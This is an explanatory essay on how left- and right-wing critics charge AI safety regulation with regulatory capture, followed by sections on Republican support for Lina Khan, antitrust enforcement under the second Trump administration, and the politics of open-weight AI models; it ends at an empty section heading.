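# Left–right convergence against AI safety regulation and its limits

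## The critics and the charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules, or the agency that enforces them, are shaped to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. A standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that once decided which airlines could fly which routes in the United States. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson recalled in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) that in 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier, meaning a large airline on the main routes.

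In the 2020s critics brought the same charge of regulatory capture against AI safety regulation, meaning rules that make developers of the most capable AI models test, report on or restrain them to prevent large-scale harm. In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Critics on the left use the term too, though often for nearly the opposite conduct. Sacks meant a company that obtains rules, whereas *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues 2026) describes companies that fend them off, partly by claiming that regulation stifles innovation.

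### The camps

Progressive antimonopolists see concentrated corporate power as the main danger and want strong antitrust enforcement. The best known is Lina Khan, who from 2021 to 2025 chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces antitrust and consumer-protection law. According to the Economic Security Project, a progressive advocacy group, when her FTC tried to restrain the largest technology companies, the industry's leaders used their money to replace the president she served under. People near this camp want more government intervention than the safety rules would bring. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that AI depends on cloud computing, search engines, app stores and the trade in personal data, markets that Congress left largely alone while a few companies came to dominate them. They want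 a new expert agency, and they want Congress to address these older markets as well as the new models.

Populist conservatives such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, also distrust large technology companies and are willing to use government against them. Ann Coulter (2026) made the populist right's version of the capture charge in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, arguing that AI companies benefit from alarm about AI.

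Unlike the populists, libertarians worry more about the state than about any company, and they oppose most regulation, including most antitrust enforcement. Grouping the two together as "the right" makes the politics of AI look stranger than it is. Most of the Republican praise for Khan comes from populists, whereas a consistent libertarian would see her FTC as an example of the state power that worries them.

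Startups and their investors call themselves Little Tech when they lobby separately from the largest companies. They fear rules that big competitors can easily comply with, and they want light regulation and the freedom to build on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, the venture investor Kyle Harrison (2025) accused the leading AI companies of "pulling up the ladder behind them". He traced each company's position to its interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had invested billions in closed models and sold the computing power behind them, while Meta backed open models because it mainly wanted to improve its own products. This reasoning is fair, but it applies equally to venture investors, who own stakes in the startups that lighter rules would help.

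The safety movement consists of researchers, advocates, funders and company staff who believe advanced AI could cause catastrophe and want it restrained. They want government to find out what the most capable models can do and to be able to stop a dangerous one. Some of them work at or run the companies they want restrained, which is much of the reason the charge of regulatory capture is persuasive.

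### The argument, premise by premise

Large AI firms ask for rules, and critics argue that these rules protect those firms because compliance has fixed costs that small rivals bear less easily. The critics conclude that government should reject the rules.

Vice President JD Vance made nearly all of this argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He told the audience to be suspicious "when a massive incumbent comes to us, asking us for safety regulations", and to ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. His example of compliance costs was the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) complained that small firms must pay endless legal costs or risk massive fines, and that some simply block European users. He said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyze a promising technology, and that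 American law would instead keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers on a level playing field". As a senator, Vance had praised Khan, but a libertarian could agree with his conclusion in Paris, and the free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a departure from the gloom of earlier summits.

There is good evidence that the large firms ask for rules. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating the most capable models, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from the agency's first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, like the one that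 polices American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes an American-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

Paul Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, questioned the executives' sincerity, calling their apocalyptic warnings a "misdirection play" that hides a reluctance to regulate themselves and forestalls government oversight. He reasons that national and global rules take years, while a company can tighten its own testing tomorrow, so if Amodei believes that developers must slow down, he can slow down Anthropic. The usual reply is that a company that slows alone lets less careful rivals take the lead, and Amodei himself has written of a commercial "race to the bottom". Barrett's charge is also hard to combine with the capture charge, because an executive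 who expects to profit from a rule wants Congress to pass it, whereas the executives Barrett describes ask for rules in order to delay them. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, offers an explanation that fits both charges, which is that companies support narrow rules to prevent broad ones. She noticed that OpenAI's calls for regulation always carry a qualifier, such as a threshold that only future models would exceed, and so leave out everything the company already sells.

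The second premise follows from arithmetic. A hypothetical law might require every developer to write a safety plan, hire outside testers and keep records, which would cost each one $10 million a year regardless of size.

| Firm | Annual revenue | Bill as share of revenue | Share if firms under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Challenger | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
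| Startup | $40 million | 25% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the startup pays a share of its revenue 500 times as large as the large developer's. The whole gap comes from the fixed cost, *F*. A firm with revenue *R* pays *F/R + v* of its revenue, where *v* is any cost per dollar of revenue, and only *F/R* differs between firms. A fee of 1 percent of revenue would take the same share from every firm.

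If a rule exempts firms with revenue under $500 million, a startup pays nothing to comply while its largest competitor still pays. Such exemptions are Amodei's main defense. He wrote in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) goes further and would apply a statute to large developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses.

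The exemption weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. The challenger in the table still pays about 33 times the large developer's share, and is probably the firm the market leader worries about. Regulation can also cause delays. Sacks warned that a licensing agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", and a company with one product and a year's cash can't wait as easily as Google can. Axios likewise expected certification to be much harder for startups and open-source developers than for companies that already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts.

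A heavier relative burden also does not show that a rule protects anyone from competition. The burden has to keep out a rival who would otherwise have competed, and at the frontier other costs are far larger. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The hypothetical $10 million compliance bill is 0.02 percent of that. Most startups cannot afford the chips to build the largest models, with or without compliance costs. The third step is more plausible for developers who work cheaply some way behind the frontier, if a law reaches them at all. Amodei's summary, that "it's complicated and really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", is self-interested but seems right.

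### Where the camps part

Even if the first three steps hold for some law, it doesn't follow that government should reject it, since a rule that slightly favors large firms can still do much to protect the public. Kahn gives the example of restaurants. Big chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than family businesses do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and their customers are better off with the rules. To conclude that government should reject the law, a critic also needs a claim about what government can be trusted to do, and the camps disagree about that.

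Libertarians add that incumbents will bend almost any rule to their advantage. The magazine *Reason* has repeatedly applied this argument to Anthropic. Its article *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* held that scepticism is warranted whenever the head of an incumbent firm calls for more regulation. Later that year Reason (2025) concluded that regulation would benefit only Anthropic and other firms with enough capital to comply. The R Street Institute offers a theory called "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, bootleggers supported them for the profits, and together they got the law passed. In AI, the safety movement would be the Baptists and the large companies the bootleggers. This theory is stronger than the accusation that executives invent the danger, because it doesn't require anyone to lie.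 But it explains only how a law might pass and who might gain from it, not whether the safety movement is right about the danger. Libertarians conclude that there should be fewer rules. Kahn's restaurant example is unlikely to change their minds, since many of them would also do without much of the regulation of food.

Critics on the left share the suspicion of regulatory capture but conclude that AI needs different rules and stronger enforcers. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. He objects to the companies writing the rules. An earlier article in The New Republic, Noah's magazine, had already distinguished the dangers of AI from the companies' account of them, arguing that scams and automated warfare deserve governments'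 serious attention but "do not add up to a new god". Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that an unrestrained commercial race is a recipe for the worst outcomes. He also observes that Anthropic is winning that race, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. Barrett is a partial exception, because he would welcome vigorous self-regulation as a first step while Congress works to write the best of it into law.

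The conservative columnist Timothy Carney argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that "capture" is the wrong word. He says industry doesn't need to capture these rules because it already has custody of them as "the father of the regulations", and he calls the result "regulatory robbery". The distinction affects which safeguards work. The airline board existed before the airlines could influence it, and a government can protect an existing agency with independent staff and limits on hiring from industry. Those safeguards do little good if a company drafted the statute.

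In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill of this kind in Congress. It would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to a Politico report quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026). Brian Merchant, a left-wing critic of the industry, called the bill a bad joke. He and Carney both object to companies writing their own law. But Merchant thinks such a law restrains the companies too little, whereas a libertarian would fear that it restrains their competitors too much, so no change to the thresholds could satisfy both.

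### The legal tools

Testing before release means that someone examines a model for dangerous abilities before the public gets it, while approval means that the developer may not release it until the government consents. Approval attracts the capture charge most strongly because it creates a gatekeeper. Platformer reported that Trump abolished the previous administration's testing requirements in January 2025, but that by May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved alarmingly good at breaking into computer systems. In June the government used its export-control powers to make Anthropic cut off access to two models. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* raised the possibility that Anthropic would end up with the regime it had wanted all along, in which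 government "must bless new AI models" before the public can use them.

*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, enforced through lawsuits after the harm occurs. It needs no new agency, and developers don't have to wait for approval. Under a negligence standard, the victim must show that the developer was careless, while strict liability requires only that the product caused harm. Liability can still burden small firms, because one verdict may bankrupt a startup and insurance may be hard to buy. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have all sought permission to exclude AI products from their coverage, according to an article carried by the National Education Policy Center. In the Washington Examiner, a writer on the free-market right listed new liability costs and disclosure laws among the ways Anthropic would shut out competitors.

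*Antitrust* law forbids competitors to fix prices or divide up markets, forbids a company to build or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals, and lets the government challenge mergers that would reduce competition. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring cases. Antimonopolists regard antitrust law as the direct remedy for concentrated power. It can also obstruct safety agreements, because rival developers who jointly promise to slow down are competitors agreeing to restrict output. This conflict led to a request in 2026 for an antitrust exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

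*Consumer protection* covers products already on sale. The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and the states have similar statutes. An enforcer can act on evidence that a company misled its customers or injured them in a way they could not reasonably avoid, without a new AI law or a forecast about future models. According to West, the companies carefully leave their current products out of their requests for regulation.

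Under *preemption*, federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, set a maximum that they may not, or forbid state rules without replacing them. In 2025 the House proposed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Amodei argued against the moratorium in *The New York Times*, *Reason* interpreted his essay as an attempt to reduce competition, and the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill. Capture arguments can support either side, because a single national rule spares a startup fifty sets of paperwork but also gives the largest companies a single legislature to lobby. By the summer of 2026 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all preferred national rules to a patchwork of state ones.

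## Republican praise for Lina Khan and the antitrust record that followed

Some of Donald Trump's closest allies praised Lina Khan while she chaired the FTC under Joe Biden. Commentators took this as a sign that left and right might join forces against the largest technology companies. Trump's second term, which began in January 2025, tested whether they would.

### The Khanservatives

Khan became known for a 2017 paper she wrote as a law student, "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", and 21 Republican senators voted to confirm her to the FTC in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden FTC Chairwoman Lina Khan has friends in MAGA places*. Most of those senators never became her supporters, but a few populists did.

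The best-known endorsement came from JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, on February 27, 2024, at RemedyFest, a conference organized by Bloomberg and the startup investor Y Combinator. The name refers to antitrust remedies such as breaking up a company, as The Verge's *J.D. Vance is anti-Big Tech, pro-crypto* explains. Vance said Khan was one of the few people in the Biden administration "doing a pretty good job", and admitted that most of his Republican colleagues disagreed. He liked her broad understanding of competition and didn't want policy to be "so obsessed on pricing power" that it ignored everything else. But he also worried that some people who shared his views on competition were "a little too pro-censorship", according to The Hill's *Vance: Biden FTC chief is ‘doing a pretty good job’*.

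A month later, Ball's *Biden's trustbuster draws unlikely fans* in *The Wall Street Journal* named the group "Khanservatives" and described them as mostly younger, more Trump-aligned Republicans who saw big corporations as adversaries of their voters. One of them, Florida congressman Matt Gaetz, said that as his party became more working class it was less inclined to believe that "everything big business does to people is OK". He also admired Khan's work against data brokers, which trade in personal information. When critics pointed to the cases she had lost, he replied that an enforcer sometimes has to lose cases to make good law. NOTUS's *The Biden Official With MAGA Admirers* reported that Senator Mike Braun of Indiana overheard the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren praising Khan and joined in.

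Josh Hawley was less enthusiastic about Khan than his reputation as a Khanservative suggests. He liked the "renewed vigor" of antitrust enforcement under her but called her leadership a "mixed bag" and too political. Zeballos-Roig (2024) reported in *Biden's top trustbuster faces a battle to survive, even under Harris* that by September 2024 Hawley thought confirming her again would be a "tougher lift". Zeballos-Roig approached six Republican senators who had voted for Khan in 2021. Two criticized her and the rest brushed him off. One senator didn't remember backing her. After the election, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia told Communications Daily that she wouldn't vote for Khan again.

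Vance also added reservations once he was running for vice president. In August 2024 he said that Khan was "justifiably worried" about big technology companies but sometimes too aggressive with smaller ones. According to the Washington Examiner's *Vance praises Biden-appointed FTC Chairwoman Khan for avoiding ‘ridiculous woke stuff’*, he really liked that she didn't act as a "diversity enforcer". In September he told CNBC that technology and private equity companies sometimes need to be able to buy other companies.

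Khan welcomed her Republican admirers and sought more. She appeared with Gaetz on Newsmax, a conservative television channel, and spoke to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organization. But she usually answered compliments by talking about antitrust enforcement. The journalist David Sirota interviewed her in late July 2024, shortly after Vance joined Trump's ticket, for *FTC Chair Responds to Calls for Her Firing*. He mentioned Vance's praise for her and asked whether a Republican victory would still be a turning point for the FTC. Khan replied, without mentioning Vance, that there was "deep bipartisan agreement" that illegal monopolies hurt working people.

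At a public FTC meeting in November 2024, after the election, Khan said she was grateful for support from both parties, and named Vance and Gaetz. In Bloomberg's *FTC's Khan urges agency to 'stay aggressive' after she goes* (2025), she said she had been talking a lot with her Republican successor, Andrew Ferguson. She thanked these Republicans for supporting the FTC's work and encouraged them to continue, but she didn't praise their records as they praised hers. She had good reason to be polite if she wanted her cases to survive the change of government.

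### The idea they shared

For about 40 years American enforcers relied on the *consumer welfare standard*, under which a merger or business practice is objectionable only if it harms consumers. In practice, they usually asked whether prices would rise. The legal scholar Robert Bork popularized the standard in his 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox*, and the title of Khan's paper alludes to that book. According to a Reuters report in TechCentral when Vance joined the ticket, Khan and the Khanservatives agreed that antitrust law has a broader purpose than keeping prices down.

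If the only two hospitals in a town merge, they might hold down nurses' pay without charging patients more. If two free social networks merge, the price stays at zero, but the new company has more control over what people read. An enforcer who looks only at prices would allow both mergers. Defenders of the consumer welfare standard reply that it also covers quality, choice and innovation, so a free service that gets worse after a merger still harms consumers. This partly answers the concern about social networks, but it does little for the nurses and doesn't address the complaint that one company has too much power over public debate.

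Khan's supporters had different reasons for wanting a broader standard. Khan herself spoke mainly of workers, customers and small businesses, and told Sirota that monopolies use their economic power "to buy political power". Conservatives could easily accept that last point. Matt Stoller, a progressive antimonopolist who once worked with Khan, told NOTUS that many conservatives see monopolies as government-like institutions. Gail Slater, an economic adviser to Vance whom Trump chose to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said nobody wants "tyranny.gov" but "tyranny.com" isn't much better. She later argued in a speech, *The Conservative Roots of America First Antitrust Enforcement*, that vigorous enforcement belongs to the conservative tradition.

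Many Republicans cared most about censorship. Social networks had removed Trump and several of his allies, and Semafor argues that Trump's interest in antitrust was "always, and only" about speech online. The platforms could silence people because they were so large, so breaking them up looked like an obvious remedy. Progressives often complained instead that platforms removed too little misinformation. Both sides could want to break up the same company, but the company could satisfy these Republicans by changing its moderation policy, without giving up any of its market.

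Little of the praise concerned AI, and none concerned AI safety. The nearest example came a few days before RemedyFest, when a Google AI model produced pictures of historical figures with the wrong races. Vance responded that it was "time to break Google up", according to the Washington Examiner's *Vance says FTC’s Lina Khan doing ‘pretty good job’*. He objected to a progressive company controlling information, and the same objection would apply to a search engine. Khan did talk about AI, and she supported open models in a July 2024 speech to Y Combinator's founders (*Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*), but these Republicans didn't praise her for it. Agreement about Khan is therefore weak evidence of what anyone thought about safety regulation.

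### The libertarian objection

Steidler, in *‘Khanservatives’ Have Radical Economic Beliefs*, told Hawley, Vance and Gaetz to reconsider their praise for Khan. Writing for the Lexington Institute, a think tank in Virginia, he argued that she was using the FTC for radical economic change, stretching the law and neglecting consumers. He defended Bork's standard as common sense, arguing that a merger that harms no consumer should go ahead. He also pointed out that many small-business founders plan to sell to larger companies, so an agency that discourages mergers can hurt the people it is trying to help.

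On March 11, 2025, the Senate confirmed Slater with the support of most Democrats. Rand Paul of Kentucky, the Senate's best-known libertarian, was the only Republican to vote against her. An article in RealClearMarkets defended his position with a better argument than the usual one about prices. The argument was that if enforcers may consider anything they think important, progressives can use antitrust law to strengthen unions and conservatives can use it to stop companies' diversity programs. The article also blamed much of the censorship on pressure from the Biden administration and proposed separating technology companies from the state as the remedy. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute made a related complaint in *Tech tariffs?*, where he described the belief that private power can be as dangerous as government power as a "fundamentally progressive idea."

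A conservative reply in Newsweek objected that libertarians used "Khanservative" as an insult to make all conservative support for antitrust look unprincipled. The objection is partly fair, because Republicans have a history of enforcing antitrust law. But the libertarian argument applies even to sincere enforcers, because their wide discretion passes to successors who may have other aims.

### The Little Tech Competition Summit

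The alliance was most visible on April 2, 2025, when Y Combinator hosted the Little Tech Competition Summit in Washington. Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington* lists Khan, Ferguson, Teresa Ribera of the European Commission, Hawley, the Democratic senator Cory Booker and Steve Bannon among the speakers. Y Combinator had a commercial reason to bring them together, because its startups depend on companies such as Apple and Google to reach customers. The day before, its head, Garry Tan, had told a Senate committee that Apple's monopolistic control kept Apple's customers from the best generative AI, using its voice assistant, Siri, as his example.

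Bannon appeared on stage with Rohit Chopra, who had run the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau under Biden. The timing was odd because, according to the law professor Luke Herrine's *Market Governance in Trumpworld*, the bureau had effectively closed around the beginning of 2025, under the administration Bannon supported. Outside, Bannon greeted Khan with "My girl!" and told her, "We want you back", before they posed for a photograph. She answered that everyone was relying on him to keep the fight alive for the populist wing.

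Khan was less cheerful with reporters. Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, a few weeks earlier, and she said that anyone who wants to check monopoly power needs a government to do it. Feiner, in *Trump’s chaos is threatening the bipartisan movement to break up Big Tech*, quotes her calling this "a basic tension in the Republican project". A case against a company like Meta takes years and needs experienced lawyers, economists, and officials who can keep going when the defendant has allies in the White House. Populists who cut agencies to weaken the "administrative state" therefore lose the means to do what they promise.

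Ferguson thought the firings were acceptable. When asked what he would do if Trump told him to drop the FTC's case against Meta, he said he doubted it would happen, but that it was important to "obey lawful orders". Soon afterwards, a reporter saw Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at the White House, where Zuckerberg was trying to avoid a trial. Bannon, who was more confident, told Axios that "personnel is policy" and cited the appointments of Slater and Ferguson as proof that Trump was serious.

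The interests of the host, Y Combinator, didn't entirely match Khan's either. Dave Karpf told Gazetteer SF that many champions of Little Tech use the language of antitrust to argue for deregulation and for investors' freedom to sell startups to the tech giants. He cited a document in which the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz complained that regulators were blocking such sales. On this question Little Tech is closer to Steidler than to Khan. Y Combinator didn't write that document, but it also makes money when its startups find buyers.

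### Antitrust enforcement under the second Trump administration

For the first few months, the optimists had evidence on their side. In March, The American Prospect (2025) reported that former employees of Biden's FTC were "shocked" by how much continuity they saw. In April the FTC took Meta to trial over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and a month later Zuckerberg's lobbying still hadn't persuaded Trump or Ferguson to drop the case, according to Axios' *Big Tech's inauguration hangover* (2025). The Justice Department continued its cases against Google and its suit against the ticket company Live Nation. At first, this record seemed to contradict Techdirt's *Just A Reminder*, which had predicted in 2024 that a Trump victory would bring an "immediate and abrupt end" to Khan's kind of antitrust.

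The cases continued, but Trump's firings directly challenged *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court precedent under which a president could not remove an FTC commissioner without cause. Democrats told Axios, in *Vance allies set to flex antitrust muscle against Big Tech* (2025), that the agency was now weaker and that Trump could influence its cases directly. Two former Republican commissioners were less worried, and one of them, Noah Phillips, said that other agencies act independently without such protection from removal. A sitting Republican commissioner later left, leaving only Ferguson and his ally Mark Meador on a commission designed for five.

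#### The Justice Department

The Justice Department's antitrust division changed more. In July 2025 the department fired Roger Alford, one of Slater's deputies. He then said in a speech that lobbyists with little knowledge of antitrust were bypassing the division's leaders to seek "special favors with warm hugs", according to The Verge's *How the MAGA goon squad became tech lobbyists*. Live Nation had been paying Kellyanne Conway, a senior aide in Trump's first term, as a consultant. *Feuding, Factions, and MAGA Operatives Drive Trump’s Antitrust Policy* (Kaminsky, 2025) describes her meeting the department's chief of staff about the Live Nation case in June. Bannon still called tough antitrust policy "absolutely central to MAGA" that September.

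The administration forced Slater out on February 12, 2026, days after another deputy quit. Officials offered several explanations, including the cost of living and a trip to Paris for an OECD conference. Semafor acknowledges that the department had management problems but says the larger cause was that Trump wanted more deals. Herrine notes that Vance did not publicly object as the officials who favored enforcement left, although Slater had been his adviser.

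Her replacement had still not taken over months later. Omeed Assefi ran the division temporarily, and by late June he was planning to leave (Godoy, 2026, *Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head*). Stanley Woodward, a senior Justice Department official, then took direct control without an announcement, Law360 reported in *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. In September he defended the role of political appointees in antitrust and said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials.

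Trump chose Adam Candeub, the top lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, to lead the division permanently. Candeub fits the populist description, and Mallon (2026), in *Trump's antitrust pointman could reshape Big Tech cases against Google and Apple*, calls him a leading critic of the big technology companies. At his Senate hearing on August 5, several Democrats questioned his independence, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence*. After Slater and Alford, this was a more useful question than whether he was a populist, because Slater had wanted to bring cases and that didn't help her when companies could appeal to someone above her.

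Libertarians have little reason to celebrate this result. They wanted fewer cases under a predictable rule, but a company that avoids a case by hiring the right consultant learns nothing about what the law allows.

#### The FTC

Ferguson also told staff that the 2023 merger guidelines, which Khan's FTC and the Justice Department had drafted under Biden, would remain in force. The guidelines aren't law, but they indicate which mergers the government is likely to challenge. The agencies measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the results. If a merger leaves the total above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100, they presume that it is illegal unless the companies can show otherwise. The previous guidelines set those figures at 2,500 and 200.

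Suppose six firms have market shares of 30, 20, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent. The squares of their shares add up to 2,000. If two of the smallest firms merge, the total rises to 2,200, which makes the merger presumptively illegal under the 2023 guidelines but wouldn't have under the old ones. The new guidelines are clearly stricter, though RealClearMarkets exaggerated in claiming that they let the government challenge almost any merger that raises a firm's market share, since a court still has to agree. Ferguson could have withdrawn the guidelines but didn't. He also defended a Biden-era rule requiring companies to disclose more before they merge. When the FTC lost a court case over the rule to the Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, it called the chamber "a left-wing, open borders supporting activist group".

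He stopped defending Khan's ban on non-compete clauses, which keep workers from moving to a rival employer. The ban would have covered nearly all workers, but the new leadership believes the FTC Act doesn't let the agency make general rules about competition. The FTC still pursued individual employers over such clauses, so a worker might get help, but only if the agency chose their employer. Populists who admired Khan's concern for workers got only this part of her policy.

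The commissioners were divided over AI before Khan left. In January 2025 the FTC published a staff study of partnerships between the big cloud companies and AI developers, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Ferguson concurred in part and dissented in part. The study covered market power, including the developers' dependence on their investors for computing power, but not model safety. Under Ferguson, the FTC withdrew Khan's order against Rytr, an AI writing tool.

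Some of what Ferguson added supports the libertarian warning about discretion. He suggested that Apple's news service might be deceiving customers by featuring right-wing outlets too little, and warned law firms that their cooperation on diversity in hiring might be illegal collusion. RealClearMarkets had used diversity programs as its example of what conservatives might target with antitrust law. But few of these warnings went beyond letters, and the one about Apple relied on consumer-protection law, which did not come from Khan's broader view of antitrust.

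#### Was the alliance always overblown?

Writing a year and a half after Trump chose Vance, Herrine calls it "nonsense" that the choice marked a turn away from free-market orthodoxy. He says the possibilities for an alliance were overblown even in 2024, because Vance and Hawley were "fair weather anti-monopolists at best" with few allies in their party. In his view, the old Republican policy gave way to government in the interests of Trump, his family and his friends. He considers the FTC a partial exception, which he attributes to Ferguson's ambition to become a senior judge. He argues that Ferguson's loud attacks on Trump's cultural enemies protect some ordinary enforcement, but that Ferguson avoids confronting powerful companies on good terms with the president.

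Herrine is right that few Republicans wanted stronger antitrust enforcement, and the evidence was available in 2024. Vance himself said that few Republicans agreed with him, Hawley was already complaining, and Zeballos-Roig could hardly find a senator willing to defend the vote for Khan. The charge of insincerity is harder to prove. Slater seems to have lost her job partly because she resisted political settlements, which is evidence that her commitment to enforcement was sincere. The 2023 guidelines also stayed in place after the party in power changed. Herrine attributes this to Ferguson's ambition, but ambition could explain almost anything Ferguson did. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a few Republicans wanted stronger enforcement but had influence only while Trump was angry with the same companies.

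Those companies stopped giving him reasons to be angry. Elon Musk had bought Twitter, and Meta and YouTube gave up most attempts to control political speech. Officials across the administration now consider the problem of tech companies' power largely solved, according to Semafor. The Justice Department still wants stronger remedies against Google's advertising business, but the White House no longer supports the wider antitrust campaign. Y Combinator's Luther Lowe has turned to Europe, and encourages startups to bring evidence to the European Commission under its Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms.

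AI gave the administration another reason to make peace with big technology companies. In Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* (2025), Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a populist conservative think tank, offered two explanations for the change. Technology executives had befriended the White House and were now directing its decisions, or officials sincerely thought AI was so new and disruptive that they should pause and reconsider their whole approach to regulating technology. An FTC spokesman said the agency was proud to support Trump's aim of keeping the country ahead in AI and still held lawbreakers to account. The same week, in November 2025, the Justice Department approved Google's $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz.

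By then Khan and Bannon, the two people in the photograph, also disagreed about Zohran Mamdani, the newly elected mayor of New York. Khan was helping to lead his transition, while Bannon was calling for the Department of Homeland Security to investigate whether Mamdani was in the country legally.

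## Support for open-weight models on the left and the right

On July 25, 2024, ten days after JD Vance joined Trump's ticket, Lina Khan told startup founders at Y Combinator that open-weight models could reduce the largest companies' control over AI. Vance had also been defending open models, mainly because he thought closed ones had a left-wing bias. A year later, the Trump administration made support for open models federal policy. Khan, Vance and the administration had different reasons for supporting open models, and these differences began to matter in 2026, when the strongest open models were Chinese.

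### Khan's speech at Y Combinator

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Khan said the FTC preferred the term "open-weights models" to "open source" because the definition used for software doesn't fit AI neatly. Source code shows programmers how a program works, but a developer can publish a model's weights without revealing the training data or how it made the model.

Khan began with Linux, a free operating system that now runs the New York Stock Exchange and CERN's particle accelerators, and said some of Y Combinator's most successful companies might never have existed without free software. AI is harder for newcomers because a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt, costs so much to build. A developer needs specialist engineers, vast computing power and data, and the biggest technology companies have a head start. Khan argued that companies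 controlling these inputs can shut out rivals who lack them, leaving customers with fewer products from fewer companies.

Open weights help startups because they can begin with a finished model and spend their money on the product instead of on training. Their investors can back new uses of AI without paying for the same groundwork again. Startups are also less exposed to what Khan called the "arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers". Customers use a closed model through its owner's API, and the owner can raise the price at any time.

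Suppose a startup with $5 million sells a tool that summarizes contracts. Training a suitable model would cost $50 million, so the startup rents a closed one for $1 million a year and builds the product around it. If the model's owner triples the price, the startup has to pay $3 million a year or rebuild around another model. With an open-weight model, it might pay a cloud company $600,000 a year for the computers to run it. If that company raised its price, the startup could move the weights to a competitor.

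But the startup still needs computers that can run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip can hold, so most startups would have to rent hardware from the kind of company Khan was worried about. Open weights spread the benefits of training, but somebody still has to pay the $50 million, so Khan's argument depends on a developer that can afford to train a model and has a reason to give it away.

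Khan partly anticipated this problem. She said it matters who owns an open model, because companies sometimes use openness to attract developers and grow quickly, then close the product once users can't easily leave. She cited the FTC's case against Meta, in which the agency said the company had let outside developers connect their apps to Facebook and later restricted apps that challenged it. She also warned that a developer can publish weights under a license that stops anyone from using them to compete. Her last concern was crime, since people were already using AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of others without their consent, including images of children.

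She offered no remedy for these crimes beyond being "clear-eyed about the risks", and she didn't discuss whether some future model might be too dangerous to release. She said openness was only one way to help startups. She also defended the ban on non-compete clauses, the FTC's suit to stop the chipmaker Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and its inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. She saw open weights as a complement to antitrust enforcement.

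### Other reasons for the same conclusion

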